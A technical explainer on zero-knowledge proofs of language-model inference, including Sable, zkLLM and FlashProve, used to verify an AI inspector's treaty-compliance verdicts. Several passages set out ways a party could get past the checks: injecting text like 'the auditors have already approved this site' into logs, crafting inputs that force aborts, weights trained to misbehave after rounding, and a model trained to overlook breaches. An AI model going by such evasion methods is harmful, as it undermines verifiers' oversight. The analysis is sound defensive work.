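For each position in the text, an attention head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. In Qwen2.5-32B each has 128 numbers. To process a position, the head multiplies its query with the key of every position up to and including itself, which gives one score s per position. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights. The weight of position j is

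e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the softmax weights. Sable subtracts the largest score, so no exponent is positive and no exponential exceeds 1.

Take a row with three positions, scores 5, 4 and 4, and values 7, 2 and −1 (using only one number from each value list). The exact output is about 4.24. The proof follows Sable's steps, here with the small exponential table from above:

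1. **Scores.** The scores are matrix products, so sumcheck proves them. The prover doesn't have to commit to them.
2. **Row maximum.** The prover claims that the maximum is 5 and that it comes from the first position. A lookup shows that the prover used the actual key from that position, a range check shows that the position is not later in the text than the current one, and sumcheck shows that the key and the query give 5. This proves that 5 is one of the scores, but not yet that it is the largest.
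3. **Exponentials.** The differences from the maximum are 0, 1 and 1, and the table gives 8, 3 and 3. The lookups prove these outputs and also complete the proof of the maximum. If the prover had claimed a maximum of 4, the score of 5 would have produced the input −1, which is not in the table.
4. **Sum.** The exponentials add up to 14, which sumcheck proves.
5. **Reciprocal.** Dividing by 14 is roughly the same as multiplying by 18 and dividing by 256, since 256/14 is about 18.3. A second table provides the 18. Sable's sums can reach 2³⁰, too many for a table of every possible sum, so the prover keeps only the leading 16 bits. Range checks show that it split the sum correctly.
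6. **Weighted sum and rounding.** Sumcheck proves that 8 × 7 + 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 59. Multiplying by 18 gives 1,062, and dividing by 256 gives 4.15, which rounds to 4. A range check shows that 1,062 + 128 − 256 × 4 = 166 lies between 0 and 255, and another keeps the 4 itself within bounds.

Sable saves a lot of work by dividing only at the end. At position 4,096, a head would need 4,096 rounded divisions to turn every exponential into a weight. Sable instead divides and rounds only the 128 numbers in the head's output.

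Solberg proves that, for given inputs, these checks accept exactly one output at every step. This matters to B because if some checks accepted two neighbouring roundings, A could try different combinations of roundings until the result changed from "not compliant" to "compliant", and the proof would still be valid.

The other non-linear steps need the same tools. For normalization, the prover uses sumcheck to prove the sum of the squares in a row, a table to look up one over its square root, and a range check to cover the rounding of each rescaled number. An activation function needs one more table. When the inspector always takes the highest-scoring token, the prover uses a range check for each of the 152,064 vocabulary entries to show that none scores higher than the chosen token. A 97-token verdict needs about 15 million of these lookups, a tiny part of the total.

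### zkLLM and zkGPT

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) introduced two methods, tlookup and zkAttn, the second of which handles attention. tlookup applies the LogUp identity to whole tables of activations and proves it with sumcheck. It can use thousands of GPU cores at once, whereas many lookup arguments of the time had to process their data sequentially.

zkAttn avoids proving a maximum. The prover shifts each row of scores by whatever amount makes the exponentials add up to 1, so they are already the finished weights. It is hard to prove that the shift itself is right, so the proof checks only that each row adds up to 1. To keep the tables small, zkAttn splits each shifted score into digits and multiplies the results. For example, e^(−0.347) is e^(−0.3) × e^(−0.04) × e^(−0.007), so three tables of ten entries replace one of a thousand.

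Because the exponentials are rounded, a softmax row seldom adds up to exactly 1, so the check presumably has to tolerate small errors. Solberg notes that zkLLM approximates the non-linear functions without fixing the exact integer model it proves. This approximation is probably good enough to catch a company that serves a cheaper model. It is less reassuring for A and B, whose verdict might depend on a choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores.

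The largest run by Sun and colleagues covered 2,048 tokens of Llama-2-13B and took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU released in 2020. Their proofs were smaller than 200 kB and took 1 to 3 seconds to check. Committing to the weights took another 986 seconds, but the prover has to do that only once per model.

To avoid using a GPU, Qu and colleagues proved inference for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a 16-core processor. This took about 22 seconds and produced a 101 kB proof. They report that this is 185 times faster than ZKML, the Halo2 compiler, which needed over an hour for the same model. Their paper doesn't state the length of the text, so the time is hard to compare with those of other systems.

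Besides advice, Qu and colleagues made two main changes. The first, constraint fusion, combines neighbouring steps so that the prover rounds once instead of several times. In normalization, earlier systems rounded the mean, the variance and its square root separately. Their formula combines all three and needs one range check instead of three. In attention, they cut the roundings for each pair of positions from three to one. Fusion can't make the result less accurate, because rounding the exact value once gives the nearest whole number. But it can't combine steps across an exponential, because the table lookup needs a whole number as its input.

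The other change, circuit squeeze, uses more processor cores at once. GKR normally works through a network layer by layer, and each layer may be too small to occupy all the cores. Once the prover has supplied every rounded result as advice, the layers can be checked independently, so Qu and colleagues place the checks for all layers side by side in a much shallower circuit.

### Where the proving time goes

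*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) breaks down proving time by kind of operation. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the system proves one forward pass over them, so the breakdown also applies to inference. Liang and colleagues present the system as a proof of training, but it doesn't prove the training steps. The totals are estimates for a complete proof, because they measured each kind of operation separately on an A100, with made-up inputs, and added up the times.

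For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a 512-token text, proving took 41 to 59 seconds in total. Softmax took 56 to 64 percent of that time. All multiplications by weights together took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, normalization 2.6 to 3.1 seconds, and the activation functions 3.0 to 5.0 seconds.

Softmax takes a smaller share in Sable. Solberg measured softmax lookups at about 13 percent of the main proving phase at 4,096 tokens, excluding the work of committing to the exponentials. The share is probably smaller because Liang and colleagues prove attention over the full grid of positions, while Sable omits almost all of the half in which positions would attend to later ones and needs only one lookup for each remaining pair.

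Even in Sable, the share rises with the length of the text, reaching about 30 percent at 16,384 tokens. Softmax accounts for roughly a fifth of all lookups at 4,096 tokens and nearly half at 16,384. Most of the other lookups come from rounding.

An inspector that reads long logs would therefore spend much of its proving time on softmax. Solberg suggests using models in which most layers attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text, as some current models do, which would remove most of the pairs. Before choosing such an inspector, A and B would need to test whether it can still detect contradictions between distant log entries.

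## Committing to the model's weights and keeping them secret

The sumchecks for a model's matrix products end with claims about the values at random points of W̃, the polynomial that encodes a table of weights. The prover has to show that these values are correct for the weights it committed to before the run.

An ordinary hash of the weight file would bind the prover to its weights, but the verifier would need the whole file to check the value of W̃ at a random point, because that value depends on every weight. A polynomial commitment is just as short, but the prover can later open it at any point, which means proving the polynomial's value there without sending the weights. Proof systems for neural networks build these commitments from elliptic curves or hash functions.

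### Commitments from elliptic curves

The points of an elliptic curve can be added together. A computer can easily add a fixed point G to itself s times to get sG, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover a large s from sG. KZG, a scheme that Kate and colleagues published in 2010, uses this to evaluate a polynomial at a secret number. Someone picks s at random, publishes the points G, sG, s²G and so on, and deletes s. The prover treats its table as the coefficients of a polynomial f and combines the published points into f(s)G. This point is the commitment, and on a common curve it takes 32 bytes however long the table is.

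For example, a table of two numbers, 2 and 7, gives f(X) = 2 + 7X, with arithmetic modulo 13. The verifier asks for f(4), which is 30, or 4 modulo 13. X − 4 divides f(X) − 4 without a remainder exactly when this value is correct, and here the quotient is 7. The prover sends the quotient's value at s as another multiple of G. If s is 5, the verifier has to check that (5 − 4) × 7 equals f(5) − 4, which is 11 − 4. It has these numbers only as points on the curve, but a pairing, an operation that exists on certain curves, lets it check one multiplication between numbers hidden in this way.

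If anyone keeps s, the commitment is no longer binding. With s = 5, a prover who knew s could claim that f(4) is 6 and send 5 as the quotient, since (5 − 4) × 5 = 11 − 6. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype that commits to weights with a variant of KZG for multilinear extensions. Its setup is good enough for benchmarking but not for real use, because whoever generated the points may know s. A real deployment would need a ceremony in which many participants each contribute to s, so that nobody learns it unless all of them collude. If A and B both took part, neither would have to trust the other.

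Some systems with small proofs avoid the setup. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents one, ZK-DeepSeek, whose proofs stay the same size however deep the model is.

A large quantum computer could compute s from the published points. Its owner could then forge proofs for any commitment that relies on those points. In a dispute twenty years from now, a KZG proof might count as evidence only if someone could show that it was made before such a computer existed.

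### Commitments from hash functions

Hash-based commitments need no secret number. The prover first extends each column of weights with a Reed–Solomon code, treating the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and listing the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. For example, the weights 2 and 7 give the line 2 + 7x, whose values modulo 13 at the points 1, 5, 12 and 8 are 9, 11, 8 and 6. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so changing either weight changes at least three of the four values. In a longer column, changing one weight changes more than half of the list.

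The prover then builds a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry of the list, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left, called the root, which serves as the commitment. To reveal one entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level below the root, about 22 hashes for a tree with four million leaves. The verifier recomputes the root from these.

To open the commitment, the prover folds the list in half again and again, each time with a new random number r from the verifier. Each fold merges the value a at a point x with the value b at −x. The new entry is

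(1 − r) · (a + b)/2 + r · (a − b)/(2x)

The values 9 and 8 at the points 1 and 12 (which is −1) give 2 for the first fraction and 7 for the second. With r = 4, the new entry is −3 × 2 + 4 × 7 = 22, or 9 modulo 13. The points 5 and 8 also give 9, which is the value of the multilinear extension of the table (2, 7) at 4. In the same way, 23 folds reduce a column of 2²³ weights to the value of its extension at a random point. Another sumcheck, using the same random numbers as the folds, connects this value to the extension's value at the point the verifier needs.

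The prover commits to the folded lists along the way, and the verifier checks the formula at random positions. If the prover had changed the first value from 9 to 10, that pair would fold to 3 instead of 9. The verifier need not check every position, because a prover can reach a false result only by violating the formula at a large share of them. In Song's system, for example, the verifier checks 206 random positions. If at least 30 percent of the positions are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.7²⁰⁶, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

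These opened entries and hashes make the proofs larger. zkLLM, which uses pairings, produces proofs under 200 kB, while FlashProve's are about 19 MB and Sable's are more than 100 MB. But committing seems to be faster. zkLLM needed about 76 seconds per billion weights on an A100, while FlashProve needs about 6 on the newer H100. Cryptographers also know of no quantum attack that would break good hash functions. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers the system secure against quantum computers for this reason. For an agreement between states meant to last decades, that security is probably worth the larger proofs.

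### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In both sumcheck and the openings, practical systems use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random questions with hashes of what the prover has written so far. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes. Sable's prover draws about a million random values per proof this way, which would be far too many messages to exchange with B.

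The hash has to cover every message that the question is meant to test. In the matrix product checked by hand, a prover with a false table needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. It sent 10 + 2k² and failed when the verifier picked t = 4. If it had known t = 4 in advance, it could have sent 2 + 5k, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 7. At 4, this polynomial equals 22, which is 9 modulo 13, the same value the true tables give. If a programmer leaves the polynomial out of the hash, the prover can find t before choosing the polynomial. Mistakes of this kind have happened in real systems.

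Solberg also begins the hash's input with the weight commitment, the rules for choosing tokens, and fingerprints of the prompt and the answer, so a prover can't reuse a proof of one answer for a different answer.

Sable requires a proof of work before the prover learns which positions it must open. The prover has to find a number that gives a hash with 30 prescribed bits, which takes about a billion attempts. An honest prover does this only once, but the requirement slows down a cheat who privately tries many variations of a false proof, because each new set of positions requires another search.

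B could avoid the problem by sending the questions itself. But then a tribunal couldn't tell whether A had committed to its answer before receiving each question. A and B could collude to write a convincing exchange about a run that never happened.

### How 19,000 proofs reveal the weights

Sable's weight commitment is a single 32-byte hash, but the proofs made under it gradually reveal the weights. The prover encodes a column of 2²³ weights as 2²⁴ values and groups them into 2²² leaves of four. Each proof opens 153 random leaves, and the verifier has to see their contents to check them.

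The encoded column stays the same from proof to proof, so someone who keeps the proofs collects more and more of it. After T proofs, the chance that a particular leaf has never been opened is about e^(−153T/2²²). Each opened value is one linear equation in the weights, and any 2²³ of the 2²⁴ values determine the column. The collector therefore needs half of the leaves:

1 − e^(−153T/2²²) = 1/2

T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000

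If no positions repeated, about 13,700 proofs would be enough. Every proof opens all columns at matching positions, so the collector recovers the whole model at about the same time as any one of its longest columns. If each proof were the size of Solberg's for 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, the collection would take up about 2.7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

An inspector would take almost 1,600 years to reach 19,000 verdicts at one a month, but only 19 days at a thousand a day. The weights may not be safe even well below that number. Each opened value has 31 bits and each weight only 8, so about a quarter as many values should in principle be enough to determine the weights, although computing the weights from them would be much harder.

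### Masks and how they wear out

A masked commitment appends random numbers, called masks, to each column before encoding it. Suppose the polynomial 2 + 7X, with arithmetic modulo 13, encodes the weight 2 and the mask 7. Someone who sees only that the polynomial equals 11 at X = 5 learns nothing about the weight, because each weight from 0 to 12 has exactly one mask that gives 11. The value at a second point would reveal both numbers. In general, a column with a thousand masks can safely reveal a thousand values.

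Proofs therefore use up the supply of masks. Song points out that adding fresh masks for each proof does not help if the verifier still has to read values from the same encoded weights. Elliptic-curve commitments do not have this problem, because the prover can add a new random mask to the commitment itself each time, which is impossible with a Merkle root.

FlashProve uses a masked, hash-based commitment. Pogorelec reports that preparing it for Llama 4 Maverick takes about 39 minutes. The client then downloads about 6.5 MB once. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) reports that this download contains the commitment and two supporting proofs. Each batch uses up some of the masks, and Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches per commitment. All requests in a batch share the values opened from the weight commitment, so with 24 requests per batch, the commitment lasts for about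 16.5 million requests.

At a thousand requests a day, the commitment would last 45 years if the prover handled requests in full batches, but less than two years if it handled each one alone. The company would then have to prepare a new commitment with new masks. The new commitment would look unrelated to the old one, so the inspector should ask for a proof that it contains the same weights. The company could prove this by showing that both commitments open to the same value at a random point, without revealing the value.

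FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but not the model's architecture. The verifier learns how many layers the model has and how large they are, which some companies also treat as a trade secret. In Maverick, each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to one of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses. The choice of expert depends on both the text and the weights, so if B could see which experts ran, it might learn something about A's logs.

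Keeping the weights secret does not seem to add much to the proving time. In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve takes about as long per token and active parameter as Sable does for dense models (those without experts), although only FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different GPUs and FlashProve's texts were shorter.

Song's design avoids the limit on the number of proofs. The verifier knows which positions are opened, but the prover keeps the weight values there secret and uses them as inputs to a further proof, which shows that they match the Merkle root and pass the checks. This makes the preparation much more demanding. The encoded weights take 32 bytes per parameter, or 64 with the required table of rounding errors, so a model of Maverick's size would need 13 to 26 terabytes. Proving that the commitment was correctly formed took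 an hour for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with fewer than a billion parameters, though on a consumer GPU.

### Which model is behind the commitment

With open weights, A and B can each compute Sable's commitment from the published model and compare it with the one in the proof. They must also compute a second fingerprint, covering everything in the calculation except the weights, such as scaling factors and lookup tables. Solberg warns that the prover must never supply either value. If A supplied the exponential table, for example, it could change how the inspector distributes its attention while still using the correct weights.

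A masked commitment is harder to check because two honest people who commit to the same weights get different results. For an open model, A and B could generate the masks from an agreed seed, as long as the secrecy of A's logs does not also depend on the masks.

With closed weights, a commitment shows only that the company used the same weights each time. Suppose A spent months testing an inspector through the company's website, and the company then published a commitment. Nothing so far shows that the commitment is to the model A tested. The company might have committed to a later version, a cheaper one, or one it had trained to overlook certain breaches.

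A could solve this by asking for the commitment first and then requiring a proof with every test answer. Ten thousand test questions would use only 417 of FlashProve's batches. Under Sable's unmasked commitment, the same tests would reveal about 31 percent of the encoded weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* proposes that the developer run a whole test set and combine the proofs into a certificate of the model's score. A would then not have to check each answer, but should still choose the questions after the company has committed, so that the company can't train a model for them.

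Alternatively, an evaluator whom both sides trust could test the weights on the company's premises and compute the commitment there. This would require some of the trust that the proof was meant to remove, but only once per model.

*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to tell whether a developer had modified the model since its evaluation. For A and B, even a small update to the inspector would produce a new commitment and require new tests. A new hidden prompt should do the same, because it can change a model's verdicts without changing any weights. Song therefore includes a commitment to the hidden prompts in the model's published fingerprint.

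Closed weights also leave a gap in the soundness argument. Sable's protection against wraparound assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but Solberg says that the company behind a closed model would have to prove it once, when it releases the model. Without that proof, the company could commit to enormous weights for which the equations hold only modulo p.

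### Hiding the evidence as well

If A runs the inspector on its own logs, the logs need more protection than the weights. FlashProve already hides the intermediate values, but 孙 lists the input among the things the verifier needs. If B may not see the logs, the claim has to contain a commitment to them instead.

A plain hash of the logs would not reliably keep them secret. If B knew everything in a log except the number of chips at one site, it could hash the log with each plausible number and see which hash matched. A therefore has to add a long, secret random value to the logs before hashing them. The length of the logs can also reveal information, so A should pad them to a standard size. Song treats hidden prompts in this way and computes their hash inside the proof.

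The extra hashing would add little proving time. Solberg has built a circuit for BLAKE3, a fast hash function. Proving its equations takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block. A text of 16,384 tokens, at four bytes per token, fills 1,024 blocks, so the equations for its hash would take about 3 milliseconds to prove, compared with 398 seconds for the model's run on the same text. The masks for the intermediate values don't run out either, because the prover commits to a new trace for each proof and can choose new masks each time.

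The checks that B can no longer do by eye are harder to replace. When the logs are hidden, for example, B cannot convert the text into tokens itself. Song's proof covers this conversion and prevents ordinary text from producing the special tokens that separate instructions from data. But A could still write "the auditors have already approved this site" into its logs in plain words, and B would not see it.

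B may also learn something when A fails to produce a proof, because whether a value leaves Sable's permitted range depends on the hidden text. Song shows that such failures, however rare, eventually let an observer tell different secrets apart. If B could keep choosing new questions about the same logs, it might find some that fail only when a particular entry is present. A and B could limit this by fixing the questions, and how many B may ask, before A commits to its logs.

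## Replacing the floating-point model with an integer one

The weights behind a Sable commitment are 8-bit integers, but the released weights of Qwen2.5-32B are 16-bit floating-point numbers. A Sable proof therefore covers an integer model made from the released one. The two models usually choose the same next token, but when they don't, all the text that follows can differ too.

### Why floating-point results vary

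A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that gives its size. BF16, the 16-bit format of the released weights, keeps eight binary digits. It can represent 256 and 258 exactly, but 257 needs nine digits and rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. GPUs make these errors much smaller by keeping more digits while they sum the terms of a matrix product, but the result still depends on the order of the additions.

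That order is not random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a GPU repeats the same matrix product a thousand times and gets identical results. Yet a hosted model can give two different answers to the same prompt, even if it always picks its highest-scoring token.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) examined why results vary in widely used inference software. One cause is the number of requests the GPU processes together, because the software splits a matrix product into partial sums according to the shape of the matrices, which depends on that number. The content of the other requests made no difference. Results also varied with the type of GPU and the software version, and a major update of the numerical libraries shifted intermediate values by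 1 to 5 percent. With all these conditions fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except in some routines for integer-compressed weights, where parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

So floating-point inference can be an exact function, but it depends on more than the weights, the input and the seed. If A ran the inspector on a busy server, the verdict could depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. Developers can remove this dependence with routines that always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's version loses about 20 percent of its speed, according to Cankaya, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports very little loss for its V4 models.

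Even then, a proof would have to reproduce every rounding inside every sum. Sumcheck can prove a sum of thousands of products in one step only because no other operation comes between the additions. Integers avoid the problem because an integer sum is the same in any order. The server can split the work in any way, and the prover has to account for rounding only after the sum is complete.

### Sable's integer function

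Solberg uses 24-bit integers for the residual stream, the row of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen2.5-32B, each unit stands for 1/1,024, so the values range from −8,192 to just under 8,192. Before a matrix product, Sable reduces each row to 8-bit integers between −127 and 127, the same range as the weights. Each row of activations and each column of weights has its own power-of-two scale.

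Suppose a row contains 1,000, −290 and 45. The smallest power of two that brings them all into range is 8, and dividing by 8 and rounding gives 125, −36 and 6. If the weights are 50, 20 and −100, the product is 6,250 − 720 − 600 = 4,930. Multiplying by 8 gives 39,440, which is about 0.7 percent below the exact answer of 39,700. Because the whole row has the same scale, Sable can apply it once, after the sum. If every number had its own scale, the terms would need separate adjustments before the GPU could add them.

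A single large value makes the rounding much worse. If the same row also contained 50,000, the scale would have to be 512, and the other three numbers would become 2, −1 and 0. Language models do produce such outliers, so Solberg's conversion program applies a random rotation to the residual stream to spread them out. It also adjusts the neighbouring weights so that, in exact arithmetic, the model's output is unchanged. For example, rotating (50,000, 0) by 45 degrees gives two values of about 35,400. Across the 5,120 numbers in a Qwen2.5-32B row, a random rotation would spread the same outlier into values of around 700 each.

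Sable rounds each entry in its fixed tables, such as the table of exponentials, to the nearest whole number. It recomputes entries close to a rounding boundary with 60 digits, so the tables don't depend on the computer that made them. The softmax table holds numbers from 0 to 1,024, so a position whose exponential is less than 1/2,048 of the largest one rounds to zero and has no influence. In a log of 16,384 tokens, 10,000 positions that each had 1/3,000 of the largest weight would together have about three times that weight, but the integer model would round them all to zero. More exact softmax arithmetic didn't improve results in Solberg's tests on 2,048-token texts, but A and B should repeat that test at the length of their logs.

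When the model draws its next token at random, the draw also uses only integers. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0, −1 and −2 relative to the best. At the standard temperature (the setting that controls randomness), their exponentials, multiplied by 4,096 and rounded, are 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which total 6,157. Sable hashes the seed with the new token's position to get a 30-bit number, then scales it to this total. If the hash is 80 percent of the way through its range, the result is 4,925. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 5,602, so the model picks the second token. The model can never draw a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the best one, because that token's scaled exponential rounds to 0.

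The conversion takes under four minutes on one GPU and sets many of the scales by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical English. The conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, so it may occasionally round a weight differently on different hardware, and a single changed weight would change the commitment. A and B should therefore agree on the converted integers, because if they agree only on the released model and the conversion program, they might get different commitments even if neither cheats.

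The integer model can also run as an ordinary service. Solberg's engine for Qwen2.5-32B generates 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, compared with 25.3 for a version in FP8 (8-bit floating point) and 21.0 for the 16-bit original. With 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79 percent of the FP8 version's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

### How far the integer model differs from the original

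Solberg ran the integer models and their 16-bit originals on the same text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which token each version ranked highest at each of 296,815 positions. Solberg also compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

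| Model | Perplexity increase | Same top token | MMLU, original → integer | GSM8K, original → integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

On both Qwen3 models, the integer version stays within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. But ordinary 8-bit formats stay closer to the original. FP8 versions of the three models raise perplexity by only 0.3 to 0.7 percent and have the same top token as the original at about 95 percent of positions. An established 8-bit integer format, which still uses floating-point steps between the matrix products, also stays closer than Sable does. Most of the gap therefore can't come from limiting the weights to 8 bits.

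To find the source of the loss, Solberg made one step at a time more precise. In Qwen2.5-32B, 12-bit queries and keys closed 37 percent of the perplexity gap. Three other changes made almost no difference: a more precise softmax, a more precise activation function, and 16 bits instead of 8 for the results of one of the MLP's matrix products. The cause of the remaining 63 percent is unknown. Wider queries and keys would produce scores too large for the exponential table, so each score would need another rounding step. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30 percent at 4,096 tokens and 68 percent at 16,384.

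Other improvements add no work to the proof. Sable fixes the combined scale of a query and a key, but the first conversion of the Qwen3 models divided this scale badly between the two and left most layers' keys with only about 2 useful bits out of 8. A better division removed 53 percent of the perplexity gap in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 percent in Qwen3-32B, and raised their MMLU scores by 3.0 and 2.6 points. Better calibration may well close more of the gap without wider numbers.

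FlashProve's figures are for Llama 4 Maverick. According to Solberg, the integer model's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of WikiText-2 text and 9.4 percent on another. 孙 reports that Anthropic's researchers started from 4-bit weights released by a third party and converted those to an integer model, so the mismatch rates include the effects of both 4-bit rounding and integer arithmetic. The rates are lower than Sable's, though on a different and much larger model. Anthropic ran no task benchmark, so its results don't show how much worse the integer Maverick is at answering questions.

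*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) proves every token of answers from GPT-2, at about 174 tokens per minute, and Gemma 3, at about 86, and reports no significant loss in accuracy. A and B would also want to know how often individual answers change, because the integer model can get different questions right while its accuracy stays the same.

### When two reasoning texts part

Suppose the original Qwen2.5-32B and its integer version read the same logs, and both always write their highest-scoring token. If they agree at each position with probability 0.863, independently of the others, the average position of the first difference is

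1 / (1 − 0.863) ≈ 7.3

So the two versions' reasoning would diverge after about seven tokens. The chance that they produce the same 97-token verdict is 0.863⁹⁷, or about one in 1.6 million. With FlashProve's mismatch rates, they would first differ after about 15 or 11 tokens, and with FP8 after about 22. For a 90 percent chance of identical 97-token verdicts, they could differ at most at about one position in 920.

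These numbers probably exaggerate the difference. Disagreements are likely to cluster where several next words have similar probabilities, which leaves longer stretches of agreement elsewhere. A model also usually gives its top choice a higher probability when continuing its own writing than when predicting a Wikipedia article. And two texts can diverge at a choice between "the" and "these" and still reach the same conclusion.

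GSM8K gives better evidence of whether the conversion changes a model's conclusions, because each answer follows from a chain of the model's own choices. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 1.7 points, but on 85 of the 1,319 problems (6.4%), one version was right and the other wrong. The original alone solved 54 of these, and the integer version alone solved 31. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 50 and 32. The integer arithmetic may not be responsible for all of these differences, since some might also occur between two floating-point runs on different hardware.

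A verdict is most likely to change when the inspector gives the two possible verdicts similar probabilities. On a sample of MMLU questions, the conversion typically shifted the difference between the two leading answers' scores by about 2. (Solberg took this measurement before improving the Qwen3 calibration.) A difference of 2 means one answer is about seven times as likely as the other. If the original inspector gave "compliant" a probability of 88 percent and "not compliant" 12 percent, a shift of 2 in the wrong direction would make them equally likely. Cases that two states disagree on may well be this close.

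### Treating the integer model as the inspector

A and B could avoid the comparison by converting the model first and never using the original. They would do all their testing on the integer version, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail. If that version passes, its disagreements with the original don't matter much. A verdict that differs from the original's isn't necessarily wrong, and the original may itself give different verdicts from run to run, as the differences between hosted runs show.

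This also makes the tests more useful. If the weights are open and B finds a prompt that makes the integer inspector miss a breach, A can run the same prompt on its own hardware and get exactly the same text. With a floating-point model, A could reply, perhaps truthfully, that the failure doesn't occur on its machines.

But A and B would have to repeat work that others have already done on the original. A developer's published safety tests were run on the floating-point model, and conversion can change behaviour as well as accuracy. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B began 92 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step reasoning, while the integer version did so in 527. Solberg attributes most of this model's 1.7-point loss on GSM8K to that change of style, which the score alone would not have revealed. A similar change in how readily the inspector follows instructions hidden in a log would be much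 more serious, and only new tests could rule it out. A developer might even train weights that behave well in floating point and badly after rounding, which would make tests of the original misleading.

Every new conversion needs new tests, even if the released weights stay the same, so A and B would have to settle the calibration before testing.

Commercial providers would find this advice harder to follow, because they would have to replace the service their customers already use. 孙 reports that FlashProve is meant to return the answer first and prove it afterwards on separate hardware. If the answer came from a floating-point server, the integer model might rank a different token highest, and then an honest provider couldn't prove its own answer. Song makes this a central objection to integer models. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply by a looser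 rule than "highest score", which presumably helps. For a verdict, though, any looser rule gives A some choice of words, and a single word may be enough to change the verdict.

A and B don't have this problem, because they are setting up the inspector from scratch and can run the integer version. The inspector would be somewhat weaker and would take a few months to test, but they would have needed that testing anyway.

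### Inputs with no valid output

Sable's function is undefined if the input to an activation function falls outside its table, a scale leaves its permitted range, or scaling a number up would push it beyond 24 bits. In any of these cases, an honest prover has to abort.

Solberg searched for such inputs in about 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 artificial sequences of 4,096 tokens each, which included random bytes, a single repeated token, and phrases like those used to hijack models. None caused an abort on any of the three models. An earlier version failed when a prompt began with one of seven rare tokens for Qwen3-32B or one of two for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Solberg fixed this by limiting the scale of unusually small rows, which left the results unchanged wherever the function was already defined.

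The search covered only prompts, not text that the models wrote. It also didn't include an adversary who uses the weights to look for an input that fails. A could do this with an open model, since it controls what its logs contain. If A found a string that pushed a value out of range, it could put the string in a comment field and then truthfully report that it couldn't produce a proof.

If B can read the logs, it can run the open model and confirm that the failure was real because the function is undefined, but it still won't have a verdict. If the logs are hidden, B can't tell a real failure from a refusal. The agreement should therefore state in advance what happens if A doesn't deliver a proof, such as an in-person inspection. A would have little reason to object if ordinary logs almost never cause a failure.

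A better solution would be to define an output for every input. Sable already does this for the residual stream, where it replaces any sum that is too large with the largest permitted value. Extending such limits to the remaining cases would require more range checks, and the inspector might give poor answers on the affected inputs. But A and B could test those answers, and A could no longer escape a verdict by causing an abort.

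### Proving floating-point arithmetic directly

Song leaves the floating-point server as it is. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. The prover commits to these records, then proves for a random sample of blocks that recomputing each block from its recorded inputs gives the recorded output to within a rounding tolerance. Because every check starts from the server's recorded inputs, small differences don't accumulate from block to block and cause an honest run to fail. In tests with five models, Song checked about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other steps with no false rejections.

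The tolerance would let a provider cheat by skipping attention to positions with very small weights, because the effect on the output would be no larger than ordinary rounding. Song estimates that a provider who knew exactly which positions to skip could save 12 to 15 percent of the computation at 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55 percent at 16,000 to 32,000. An additional check on the softmax sums would reduce the savings to 6 to 8 percent and 19 to 37 percent, respectively.

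The sampling allows much more. At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response without being caught. The sampling can still catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which is its purpose, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from what it protects against. B needs protection against those small changes, because A can reverse a verdict by deleting "not". Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work about 6.6 times, and would still allow nine changed tokens in a 97-token verdict.

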